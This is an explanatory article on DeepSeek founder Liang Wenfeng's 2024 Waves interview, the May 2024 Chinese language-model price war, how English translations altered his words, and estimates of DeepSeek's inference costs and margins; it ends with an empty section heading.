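# Liang Wenfeng's July 2024 interview with Waves: DeepSeek's prices, the price war and technical idealism

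## DeepSeek, its founder and the price cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, who already ran a computer-driven investment fund, founded it in Hangzhou in 2023. In May 2024 the company began selling a new model, DeepSeek-V2, at a small fraction of what its rivals charged. By the end of the month, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were selling models very cheaply or giving them away. In July Liang told Waves, a Chinese business outlet, that DeepSeek charged slightly more than its costs, that it had not meant to start a price war, and that research came before commerce and fundraising.

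Many foreign readers found the interview only after DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous in January 2025. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) profiled Liang for Fortune on the day shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to an interview request, so Ma took Liang's opinions from the six-month-old Waves text.

### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

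According to the Chinese text of his July 2024 interview in Waves (暗涌), Liang grew up in the 1980s in a small city in Guangdong, the child of a primary-school teacher, and studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University. After university he rented a cheap room in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one field after another until it worked in finance.

High-Flyer (幻方), the firm that came out of this in 2015, is a quantitative hedge fund, which invests other people's money using computer models to pick the trades. Its assets under management passed 100 billion yuan, then about $15 billion, in August 2021. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), the industry counted it among the "four heavenly kings" of Chinese quantitative investing.

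According to Yu Lili (于丽丽) of Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on a first machine with 1,100 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and then 1 billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Liang told Yu that a few cards would have been enough for purely quantitative investing, and attributed the rest to curiosity about what AI could do. The fund bought its chips before the United States restricted their export. By one count that Yu cites, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors in 2023.

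Yu's May 2023 article was Waves' first interview with Liang and, she wrote, his first public interview in more than a decade of business. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated English translation of the 2024 interview, describes Waves as a sub-brand of 36Kr, a Chinese business and technology outlet. DeepSeek had only just received its name when Yu asked Liang who would pay for it. He pointed to High-Flyer's research budget and added that the fund gave hundreds of millions of yuan to charity each year and could redirect that money if necessary.

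Liang had also talked to venture capital firms. He said they wanted a product soon and a way to cash out, and that a company that put research first would struggle to get money from them. So DeepSeek went without outside investors partly by choice and partly because few would accept its terms. By July 2024 Waves counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models, and DeepSeek was the only one that had never raised outside capital.

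In 2023, a year before DeepSeek set a price for DeepSeek-V2, Liang was asked about a business model and said he hoped that even a small app could use large models at low cost.

### How a model is billed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Language models* puts 1,000 tokens at about 750 English words. A business that wants to use a model in its own software usually does so through a paid interface called an API. The software sends text over the internet to the provider, which runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answer. The provider charges by the token, normally at one rate for input, the tokens the customer sends, and another, often higher, for output, the tokens the model writes.

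Running a trained model for users in this way is called inference. A company can cover the cost of inference while losing a great deal of money on research and training, which are separate costs.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run DeepSeek-V2 without using the API or paying DeepSeek. The model has open weights, which means DeepSeek published its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model* describes both the open weights and the API. Many customers would still find the API easier, because running the model themselves means loading 236 billion parameters.

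Suppose a firm wants a model to read one million tokens of contracts, some 750,000 words, and write 200,000 tokens of summaries. DeepSeek listed DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, or 1 yuan and 2 yuan at home. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, at $10 and $30, and OpenAI lists the April 2024 version at the same rates. The bills come to:

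- DeepSeek-V2: 1 × $0.14 + 0.2 × $0.28 = $0.196
- GPT-4 Turbo: 1 × $10 + 0.2 × $30 = $16.00

GPT-4 Turbo costs about 82 times as much for this job. The multiple depends on the mix of input and output, ranging from 71 for input alone to 107 for output alone. Waves wrote that DeepSeek had cut "inference costs" to 1 yuan per million tokens, a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. That ratio matches the input rates, and the 1 yuan was DeepSeek's list price for input, not what inference cost the company. The distinction matters because Liang says that DeepSeek's prices were close to its costs.

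The choice of rival matters too. The next cheapest commercial model, according to The Decoder, was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the American company Anthropic, at $0.25 and $1.25. It would do the same job for $0.50, about two and a half times DeepSeek's bill. (DeepSeek came back to its 1 yuan and 2 yuan much later. As Willison, a software developer who tracks model prices, noted in April 2026, it charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V4 Flash, the smaller of its two new models.)

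### The cuts, 6 to 22 May

Chinese providers mostly quote prices per 1,000 tokens, such as 0.0008 yuan. The prices below are in yuan per million tokens, with separate input and output prices where the reports give them. They come from company announcements as reported at the time. The main sources are KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* for the first half of the sequence and Futu's *Tencent's big deal join the war* for Tencent.

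| Date (2024) | Company and model | Old price | New price | Place in the company's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek: DeepSeek-V2 | none, new model | 1 input, 2 output | flagship |
| 11 or 13 May | Zhipu: GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 | entry-level |
| 15 May | ByteDance: Doubao Pro | none, launch price | 0.8 | flagship |
| 21 May | Alibaba: Qwen-Long | 20 input | 0.5 input | main model |
| 21 May | Baidu: Ernie Speed, Ernie Lite | paid | free | lighter models |
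| 22 May | Tencent: Hunyuan-lite | 8 | free | entry-level |
| 22 May | Tencent: Hunyuan-standard | 10 input, 10 output | 4.5 input, 5 output | middle |
| 22 May | Tencent: Hunyuan-pro | 100 input | 30 input | flagship |

Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the first to cut prices after DeepSeek. KrASIA dates the cut to 11 May, while Chen and Zheng (2024), in *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut*, give 13 May. It applied to the cheap end of Zhipu's range. The company's better model, GLM-4, still cost 100 yuan per million tokens in June, after a second round of reductions that TechNode's *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (2024) reported. That was a hundred times DeepSeek-V2's input price. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, denied that the company was fighting "a simple price war".

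ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went further and priced Doubao Pro at 0.8 yuan. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) calls Doubao Pro the company's top-of-the-line model. Because 0.8 yuan was a launch price, the often-repeated 99% discount is relative to an industry average of 120 yuan, not an earlier price for the model. ByteDance supplied that average itself, according to Lv (2024) in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*.

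Alibaba's 97% price cut was real, but it applied only to input tokens. Le reports in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market* that the company cut the prices of nine models on 21 May, with the deepest cut on Qwen-Long, a model for very long documents. Alibaba presented Qwen-Long as the equal of GPT-4, according to Chen (2024) in *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest*.

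Baidu responded within four hours by making two models free. Reports differ on what kind of models these were. Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, calls both flagships, TechNode's *Price war in China's AI field expanded* (2024) describes one as entry-level and the other as "high-performance", and Lim and Le describe both as lighter versions. Lim and Le's description is the most accurate, because the free offer did not include Baidu's top model, Ernie 4.0, whose output cost 120 yuan per million tokens that month.

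Tencent followed a day later with the widest range of cuts. It made its small model free and cut the price of its large one by 70%, but the large model still cost thirty times as much as DeepSeek-V2 for input. On the same day, the voice-recognition company iFlytek offered a free Lite model and a top model at 21 yuan. Most of the free offers were for small models, and among the companies that followed DeepSeek, only ByteDance and Alibaba cut the price of a model they promoted as a leading one to DeepSeek's level.

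Lee Kai-Fu, who heads the start-up 01.AI, said on 21 May that the company would not join the price cuts and would keep its newest model at 20 yuan, because price wars leave everyone worse off.

Accounts of who began the price war also differ. Lv's headline credits ByteDance. The headline of a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024), credits Alibaba, though the story also quotes an analyst who saw Alibaba's move as a response to ByteDance. It does not mention DeepSeek. KrASIA and Chen and Zheng both trace the war to the release of DeepSeek-V2 on 6 May, and the order of events supports them. Zhipu's new price of exactly 1 yuan, set within a week, also looks like a response to DeepSeek.

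It is less clear that ByteDance was responding to DeepSeek. ByteDance set its input price just below DeepSeek's nine days later, but it named Baidu's and Alibaba's models as its benchmarks, and a company can settle a launch price well before the launch. Alibaba much more clearly responded to ByteDance, charging 0.5 yuan six days after ByteDance announced 0.8. In July, Liang said that ByteDance was the first real follower and that the other big companies then reacted to ByteDance.

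### Why it looked like a subsidy contest

Chinese internet companies had fought over prices many times before. Typically, a company sells below cost, paying for the losses with investors' money or profits from another business, until it has the customers and weaker rivals have given up. It then raises prices or sells those customers something else. Bloomberg compared the AI cuts with earlier discount battles in e-commerce, food delivery and ride-hailing. As recently as March 2024, Alibaba had cut the prices of more than 100 cloud computing services by up to 55%, and its rival JD.com had responded the same day.

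The speed of the replies also fitted the pattern. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Chen and Zheng that when one internet company cuts prices "the others have to follow or risk falling behind". He explained to Zheng that the models had become so alike that little besides price kept customers from switching. In *人工智能大模型"价格战"的原因及影响分析*, an analysis of the price war for the Chinese research institute CCID, Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia (王菲, 王宇霞; 2024) described the companies as internet "veterans" hoping to repeat the commercial strategy that had worked for them in the internet era.

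The large technology companies cut model prices to help sell cloud computing. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all rent out computing power, and their cloud businesses announced the cuts. A firm that builds a product on a cheap model will probably also need storage, databases and servers, and may well buy them from the same supplier. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) explained the cuts this way, and Mo and Baptista's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* treated them as part of a price war in cloud computing. Fu Sheng, who runs the app developer Cheetah Mobile, said in Zheng's report that start-ups have no cloud business, so they need some other way to make money.

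Still, a low price does not prove a subsidy. Wang and Wang list falling costs among the main reasons for the cuts, along with the pursuit of data and users. KrASIA wrote that the big companies could still make a profit at the new prices. Tan Dai, the president of ByteDance's cloud unit, argued that heavy use lowers the cost of each token. None of these observers gave a figure for what it cost ByteDance or Alibaba to serve a million tokens. They were inferring whether there was a subsidy from how such companies usually behave.

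The same doubt applied to DeepSeek. According to Waves, people in the industry soon called it the "Pinduoduo of AI", though Waves does not say who coined the phrase. Pinduoduo is an online marketplace that took on Alibaba and JD.com with very low prices, and DeepSeek, also a newcomer, had undercut established companies and forced them to respond. But Pinduoduo is also known for spending heavily on discounts, so the nickname could suggest that DeepSeek was subsidising its prices too. The rich hedge fund behind it could have paid for that. Waves repeated the nickname in its introduction to the July interview but rejected that reading a few lines later, writing that DeepSeek was making a profit while many of the big companies lost money on subsidies.

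## What Liang said, and how translations carried it

Waves published the interview on 17 July 2024, ten weeks after the release of DeepSeek-V2. Yu Lili wrote it and Liu Jing edited it, as they had the 2023 article. Yu's *Unveiling DeepSeek* (2024), an English translation that someone posted on GitHub, gives the full title as "Unveiling DeepSeek: A More Extreme Story of Chinese Technological Idealism". The interview is Liang's account of his own company. Yu did not ask what the model cost to run, and Liang gave no figure.

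### The reporter's label

In Waves, Yu introduced Liang as a technical idealist (技术理想主义者), meaning someone who puts a sense of right and wrong (是非观) ahead of a sense of gain and loss (利害观) and treats original research as urgent. As evidence, she wrote that only DeepSeek, of China's seven large-model start-ups, had given up on "wanting it all" (既要又要), which here means developing models and applications at once. It had no consumer app and no full plan for making money, and it gave its models away.

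Liang uses neither "idealism" nor "right and wrong" in his answers. When Yu remarked that DeepSeek seemed idealistic, like the early OpenAI, and asked whether it too would stop publishing its models, he answered only the question about publishing. He said research would always come first, but defended that priority partly on commercial grounds. When Yu asked about Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist who wants AI companies to earn money quickly, Liang replied that Zhu's approach suited companies in a hurry, and that the most profitable American companies were technology firms that had built up their strength over a long time. A company that cares a great deal about profit could accept this argument for patience.

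Later coverage attributed the reporter's label to Liang himself. In February 2025, Xinmin Weekly wrote that Liang saw DeepSeek as full of technical idealism.

### Prices

Yu began with the price war and told Liang that some people called DeepSeek the industry's catfish. In a story popular in management writing, a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them alive by making them swim. A catfish company is a newcomer that pushes complacent rivals to compete. Liang said DeepSeek had become one by accident.

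Liang said DeepSeek was working at its own pace, and that it calculated its costs and set its price from them. Its principle was to neither subsidise customers nor make exorbitant profits, and the price was slightly above cost. He had not expected people to be so sensitive about the price.

Liang did not count Zhipu's price cut, which applied to an entry-level product. He called ByteDance the first real follower because it brought a flagship model down to DeepSeek's price. The big companies' models cost them far more to run than DeepSeek's did, he said, so he had not expected anyone to join in at a loss. When they did, in his account, the price war turned into the kind of money-burning seen in the internet era. He gave no figures for his rivals' costs, which he could only have estimated from outside.

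Yu objected that cutting prices looks like a grab for users. Liang answered that winning users was not the "main purpose" (主要目的), so it could still have been a lesser one. He said DeepSeek cut prices because its costs had fallen while it was exploring the structure of its next model, and because AI should be affordable for everyone.

Falling costs allowed DeepSeek to charge so little without losing money, but it could also have charged what its rivals did and kept the difference. Liang's explanation for the low prices therefore also depends on the wish to make AI affordable and some indifference to the market. Later in the interview, he said that DeepSeek did not much care about the contest with ByteDance, that it had cut prices in passing, and that selling cloud services was not its main goal.

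### Research before products

DeepSeek's main goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Liang argued that this goal required new model structures. A company that wants to sell applications can sensibly copy the structure of Llama, Meta's open-weights model, and get a product out fast, but a company that wants AGI has to get stronger models out of limited resources.

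Liang estimated that the best Chinese work needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign work because its model structures and training methods were weaker. Learning less from the same data doubled that again, to about four times the computing power for the same result. DeepSeek's research was meant to narrow this gap. If so, the low price was a by-product of research on efficiency.

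Liang expected DeepSeek to supply the underlying models and other companies to build products on them for businesses and consumers. If a complete industry grew up this way, he said, DeepSeek would not need its own applications, though nothing stopped it from making them.

Yu asked what would protect DeepSeek if it published its inventions, since rivals could soon copy MLA, the memory-saving design introduced with DeepSeek-V2. Liang replied that secrecy gives only brief protection when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not keep others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection, or "moat", was its team and what the team had learned. MLA began as one young researcher's idea, and a group then spent months making it work. He argued that Nvidia's chips contain no real secrets either, but that a competitor needs time to assemble a team and catch up with the next generation.

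The weak point of this argument is that rivals can hire a team away. Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, reported that the phone maker Xiaomi had poached one member of DeepSeek's team in December 2024. According to a summary translated by ChinaTalk, researchers and investors who discussed DeepSeek at a closed meeting in January 2025 thought losing one person was unlikely to break its advantage.

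In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang also promised, "We will not change to closed source." He said that publishing costs nothing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that open source is more a cultural act than a commercial one.

### Money, chips and China

Asked about fundraising, Liang said DeepSeek had no plans "in the short term" (短期内). He did not respond to Yu's mention of press reports that High-Flyer might spin DeepSeek off and list it on the stock market. He said DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but the embargo on advanced chips. "Never" is a strong word, given what he had told Yu about venture capital in 2023.

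It is hard to know how short of chips DeepSeek was. ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview cites analyst Dylan Patel's guess that the company had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is newer than the A100. Participants at the January meeting put the total at 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, the version of Hopper that Nvidia made for China.

Liang spoke at greater length about China than about prices. He said the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, not the one or two years people often cite, and that a country that only imitates will always follow. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to arrive every 18 months as if they fell from the sky, when generations of engineers in a Western-led community had produced them. He considered DeepSeek-V2 quite ordinary among American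 innovations, and said it surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined in as a contributor. He thought China had enough capital but lacked the confidence and the know-how to organise talented people, which is consistent with his view that fundraising was not the way forward.

ChinaTalk noticed "a stark shift in tone" between the 2023 and 2024 interviews, with less about the idealism of open source and more about proving that Chinese teams could do original work. The interviews support that comparison. In 2023 Liang explained DeepSeek mainly by curiosity, for example about whether human thought is essentially a process of language. In 2024 he added the argument that China must stop following. Much of what had grown since 2023 was national ambition, although Waves titled the 2024 interview as a story of more extreme idealism.

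### Which claims outsiders can check

Only Liang knows whether the price war surprised him, how much he wanted new users, or how much he acted on a belief that AI should be cheap. A founder who had planned a price war would also have had reason to give the answers Liang gave in the interview.

His account of who followed whom is easier to test. The public record of May 2024 supports him on Zhipu, but less clearly on ByteDance, whose flagship model had no earlier price to cut. To check whether DeepSeek charged slightly more than its costs, outsiders can estimate its inference cost from the model's design and hardware prices. To confirm that the big companies sold at a loss, they would need those companies' costs too.

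Liang's statements about the future can be compared with what DeepSeek did later. The firmest is his promise to keep publishing models, because he attached no condition to it. His statement on funding is the loosest, because he did not say how long "the short term" was. A funding round in 2026 would therefore not make it false.

### The English versions

ChinaTalk translated the interview before DeepSeek was famous abroad. The translation's introduction mentions R1-Lite-Preview, a trial version of R1 from November 2024. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed the translation on 31 December, and the full R1 followed on 20 January 2025.

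The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) appeared a week later, on 27 January, and the American socialist site MR Online reprinted it on 7 February. It leaves out Waves' introduction and presents the outlet's Chinese name, Anyong, as the name of an interviewer. Its headline puts "We're done following" in quotation marks, but Liang does not say this in the interview. Cosmia Nebula translated both of Yu's interviews and added explanatory notes.

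The table compares four phrases from Liang's answers.

| Chinese, with its literal sense | ChinaTalk | The China Academy | Yu, translated by Cosmia Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 鲶鱼: catfish | "catfish" | "disruptor" | "catfish" |
| 稍微有点利润: slightly, a bit of profit | "just a small profit margin" | "a modest profit margin" | "slightly above the cost" |
| 短期内没有融资计划: no financing plan in the short term | "in the short term" | "No short-term plans" | "in the short term" |
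| 更像一个文化行为，而非商业行为: more like a cultural act than a commercial one | "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" | "cultural, not just commercial" | "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" |

Translating "catfish" as "disruptor" makes Liang deny more than he did. In business English a disruptor overthrows established companies, while a catfish only stirs them up. Later in the interview Liang says that the big companies' profitable old businesses leave them open to being overthrown at any time, using a different word, 颠覆. In the China Academy's version he therefore disclaims any wish to disrupt and then predicts disruption, a tension absent from the Chinese. The word "disruptor" remained in use anyway, as in the headline of CIW's *DeepSeek and the Reluctant Disruptor*. ChinaTalk kept "catfish" but guessed that it came from the television drama *Blossoms Shanghai*. Cosmia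 Nebula linked it to the sardine story, which fits Yu's question better.

The translators agree more closely on profit. "Modest" can describe a larger profit than "slightly", since many people would call a 20% profit modest. "Margin" is also the translators' word. Liang didn't specify whether he meant profit as a share of revenue (a margin) or of cost (a markup).

Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money for the moment, and the full translations all keep that time limit. ChinaTalk's own introduction leaves it out, saying that DeepSeek "has no plans to fundraise", and ArnoldIT quoted the introduction. Readers who saw only the introduction would have mistaken his short-term plans for a policy.

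The meaning of the open-source sentence changed most in translation. Liang contrasted culture with commerce, but the China Academy's "not just commercial" implies a business motive that he had played down. At the end of the same answer, Liang says that open source gives a company cultural attraction. In the Reuters profile, which Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, this became "will have soft power", a term that usually means a country's influence abroad. Liang had just been talking about engineers' pride, so he more likely meant that openness attracts staff.

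### Quotation and paraphrase in early 2025

Newspapers and broadcasters changed Liang's words more than the translators did. On 30 January 2025 The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, ran *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, whose odd English headline refers to Liang's remark that China should stop free-riding. The article quotes him as saying that "DeepSeek's purpose is not to exploit technology innovation for excessive profits", a sentence that does not appear in the Chinese. It seems to combine his rule against exorbitant profits, which concerned the pricing of one model, with a separate answer in which he said DeepSeek had not set out to make quick money from the AI boom. The article also has Liang say that the low price "was not aimed at acquiring users", when he said only that this was not the main aim.

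Zhao, writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, printed the Chinese beside the English so readers could check the quotations. The selection covers talent, innovation and China's role but omits prices, funding and the chip embargo. It mixes answers from 2023 and 2024 without dating each one. The description of DeepSeek as "more like a side project or hobby" for Liang is Zhao's own.

Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, fairly reads the interviews as a challenge to the habits of Chinese technology companies. Sun also says Liang was confident that his team includes many of China's top 50 AI experts, but Liang said that the world's top 50 might not be in China and that perhaps DeepSeek could develop such people itself.

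Some of Liang's words seem to have been translated into English and then back into Chinese. He told Waves that Silicon Valley was surprised to see a Chinese company join its game "as an innovation contributor". The China Academy translated this as "an innovator, not just a follower". Xinmin Weekly then quoted him in Chinese as saying that the company was "not merely a follower" (不仅仅是跟随者), a phrase missing from his original answer. One of the magazine's subheadings is also closer to the China Academy's English than to the Waves text.

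Several writers got the date wrong. Sun placed both interviews in 2023, and ChinaTalk's January article dated the second to November 2024, around the time of its own translation. The date matters because Liang was describing the price of DeepSeek-V2. The China Academy gave the right month but opened with a note on how cheap R1 was, and in its version Liang speaks of "the current pricing". A hurried reader in January 2025 could easily have taken this to be about R1. ChinaTalk's translation of the answers is the safest of these English versions for what Liang said about prices.

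### No mention of AI risk

ChinaTalk pointed out in its introduction that DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". In the interview, Liang said that AGI might take two, five or ten years and would come within his lifetime. Yu did not ask whether it could be dangerous, and Liang did not raise the subject. It did not come up in 2023 either; the closest Liang got was saying he hoped a few companies would not monopolise the technology.

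This may be partly because Yu was writing about business and asked questions about it. An editor may also have cut parts of the interview, and a founder can worry about a danger without discussing it with a reporter. The interview is therefore poor evidence of what Liang privately believes, and it contains no information about DeepSeek's safety work.

Still, Liang had chances to discuss risk when Yu asked him twice about giving models away and once about what the industry would eventually look like. Someone who saw misuse or loss of control as a central problem would have had reason to mention it there, because a company cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Liang weighed openness in terms of competition, pride and recruitment, and left risk out of his public case, whatever he thought about it.

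Liang seems to have remained silent about the dangers of AGI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyzes an unconfirmed transcript of a closed investor meeting, leaked in July 2026, and notes that these dangers "never come up" in four hours. ChinaTalk suggests that Liang may be less worried about them than others are. But investors deciding whether to invest have their own reasons to ask about revenue and chips, so this second omission adds only a little evidence about his views. Others in the Chinese industry did raise the subject. At the closed meeting in January 2025, one participant noted how much time Anthropic had spent on AI security and said DeepSeek would have to consider the matter if it wanted recognition in Western markets.

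## What costs and price lists show about pricing near cost

DeepSeek's May 2024 technical paper on DeepSeek-V2 gives the model's speed on a particular server. That speed, the price list and the rent for such a server together show the gap between DeepSeek's prices and its costs.

### Why DeepSeek-V2 was cheap to run

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. To avoid reprocessing that text at every step, the server stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in a "KV cache". Some of these numbers, the "keys", determine how relevant the token is to what comes next, and others, the "values", carry its content.

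The cache affects cost because it takes up memory on the graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU loads the model's parameters from memory at every step, and each load serves all the users on that GPU at once. If the caches are small enough to fit 200 conversations instead of 50, the same machine produces far more tokens per hour.

DeepSeek-V2 shrinks the cache with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which Liang discussed with Yu. Each layer of the model has 128 "heads", which detect different kinds of connection in the text. The standard design stores a separate key and value for each head, each 128 numbers long, so each token takes up 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. MLA compresses these keys and values into one shared list of 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, and computes each head's key and value from the list. The total is 576 numbers per layer, about a fifty-seventh of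 the standard amount.

The paper itself reports a cache 93.3% smaller than that of DeepSeek 67B, the company's previous large model. DeepSeek 67B already shared keys and values among its heads, so it was harder to improve on than the standard design. Some of the saving comes from storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16.

The other saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts, which splits most layers into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each of these layers in DeepSeek-V2 has 160 experts, of which six run for each token, plus two more that always run. Only 21 billion of the model's 236 billion parameters, about 9%, are used for any one token. All 236 billion must still be held in memory, so the design saves the most for a provider with many users at once.

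According to the paper, DeepSeek-V2 could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast as DeepSeek 67B. On a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips, it generated more than 50,000 tokens per second across all users and processed more than 100,000 input tokens per second.

DeepSeek has continued in this direction. Its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. In September, DeepSeek (2026) reported that its newest model's cache is 1/437 the size of its first model's. These figures support Liang's explanation that costs fell because of research on model structure.

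### What a server could earn in 2024

Suppose one eight-GPU server generates 50,000 tokens per second without a pause, and DeepSeek sells every token at the list price of $0.28 per million. Suppose also that each GPU rents for $2 per hour, the figure DeepSeek used for the H800 in February 2025.

- Output per hour: 50,000 × 3,600 = 180 million tokens
- Revenue per hour: 180 × $0.28 = $50.40
- Rent per hour: 8 × $2 = $16
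- Load needed to break even: $16 / $50.40 = 32%

At full load, the markup is 215% and the margin is 68%. If the rent in 2024 was $4 per GPU, the server would have to run at 63% of full load to break even.

At 100,000 tokens per second and $0.14 per million, a server that only processes input also earns $50.40 an hour, the same as one that only generates output. Output tokens cost customers twice as much as input tokens and took DeepSeek's servers about twice as long to process. A company that worked out its costs first, as Liang said DeepSeek did, would arrive at this kind of price list. The speeds are round numbers, though, so the match may be partly luck.

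No provider keeps its servers full all the time, because demand falls at night and the company needs spare machines for busy hours. At an average load of 35%, revenue would have been $17.64 an hour, 10% above the rent, which fits "slightly above cost" fairly well. At 25%, DeepSeek would have lost money. It has not published its load for 2024.

The 50,000 tokens per second is also a maximum. In February 2025 DeepSeek's servers each averaged about 14,800 tokens per second when generating output, though they were running a larger and slower model by then. At that speed and the 2024 price, a server would have earned $14.92 an hour, slightly less than its rent. The estimate therefore shows that DeepSeek could charge 1 yuan and 2 yuan without a subsidy, but not how large its profit was.

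### The 545% figure of February 2025

Suspicions that DeepSeek subsidized its prices continued after DeepSeek-V2. The subtitle of *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published at the end of January 2025, included the phrase "Subsidized Inference Pricing". A month later, DeepSeek published the costs and theoretical revenue of running its V3 and R1 models for one day. The company had never before disclosed anything about its profit on inference, according to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*.

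DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 eight-GPU servers that day. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Of the input tokens, 342 billion were "cached", meaning the servers could reuse earlier work stored on disk. DeepSeek priced the whole day's traffic at R1's rates, which were $0.14 per million tokens for cached input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output.

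- Theoretical revenue: $562,027
- Cost: 226.75 × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072
- Profit: $562,027 − $87,072 = $474,955
- Markup: $474,955 / $87,072 = 545%
- Margin: $474,955 / $562,027 = 84.5%

DeepSeek's post said that actual revenue was much lower because V3 cost customers less than R1, the website and app were free, and the API was cheaper at night. Some later accounts left out this caveat. ChinaTalk wrote in 2026 that R1's API "earned the lab" the full $562,027 at a 545% "profit margin". DeepSeek never took in that sum, and a profit margin cannot exceed 100%.

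Actual revenue was lower than the theoretical figure, but DeepSeek did not publish the share of traffic that customers paid for, so the difference is unknown. DeepSeek needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover its costs. Billing all traffic at V3's prices of $0.07, $0.27 and $1.10 would have brought in about $280,000. If two thirds of that traffic had been free, revenue would have been about $93,500, 7% more than the cost. The theoretical 545% markup is therefore compatible with either a very small or a large profit across the whole service.

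DeepSeek's cost figure is also incomplete. It includes only rent for the machines, and that rent is notional because DeepSeek runs its own. It leaves out salaries, research and model training.

### The ten-month rule

Liang's next known explanation of his prices comes from a transcript of his closed meeting with incoming investors on 20 May 2026. According to *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026), a recording lasting 3 hours and 44 minutes leaked, and a Chinese transcript circulated in late July. The transcript opens with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and speech recognition garbled some names and numbers.

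ChinaTalk treats the text as genuine and mentions reports that the leak made Liang furious, which would suggest that the text wasn't invented. Beliūnas also notes that the pricing rule in the transcript is consistent with the 545% figure. That is weak evidence, because the figure had been public for over a year and a forger could have used it. The transcript is probably real, but its exact words are less certain than those of the Waves interview.

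In the transcript, Liang calls it a reasonable profit when DeepSeek buys a batch of machines and earns back their price in ten months. He equates this with "six times" profit (六倍利润). Whether that is right depends on how long a machine lasts:

- Five years: 60 months / 10 months = 6
- Three years: 36 months / 10 months = 3.6

Later in the meeting, Liang says a company can write off Nvidia's chips over five years but Huawei's over three at most, so "six times" fits a company that runs mainly on Nvidia chips.

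Strictly, the 6 is revenue divided by the purchase price, so the profit is five times that price, before electricity and upkeep. The calculation also relies on a machine earning as much in its fifth year as in its first, which is optimistic when prices keep falling. Theoretical revenue in the February 2025 disclosure was a similar 6.45 times cost, but that cost was based on rent, not the purchase price.

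Liang says DeepSeek could charge more because demand barely responds to price at this level. He thinks doubling the price would nearly double revenue, while cutting it further would add little use because everyone can already afford the service. Even if he is right, a low price could still draw customers away from a rival.

Liang also tells the investors about a model that DeepSeek first priced high for fear of too much demand. The staff were unhappy, and when he cut the price to a quarter, people cheered in the company's group chat. The model is probably V4-Pro. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) dates a permanent 75% cut to 22 May, two days after the meeting. The word "permanent" suggests that a temporary discount came first, which would explain why Liang could already describe the cut at the meeting.

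One listener wrote on the screen that a ten-month payback meant too much profit. Liang agreed that there was still room to cut. He said others could not manage a ten-month payback at DeepSeek's prices. Companies such as Alibaba or Tencent, he said, probably had costs several times higher. As in 2024, he gave no figures for their costs.

Liang also gives a commercial reason for restraint in pricing. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them. He says these sellers cannot compete when DeepSeek takes six times profit, because their costs are too high. If DeepSeek wanted a hundred times profit, a seller with twenty times its costs could still undercut it. Publishing the weights therefore limits what DeepSeek can charge, regardless of Liang's views on affordability.

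### DeepSeek's prices since 2024

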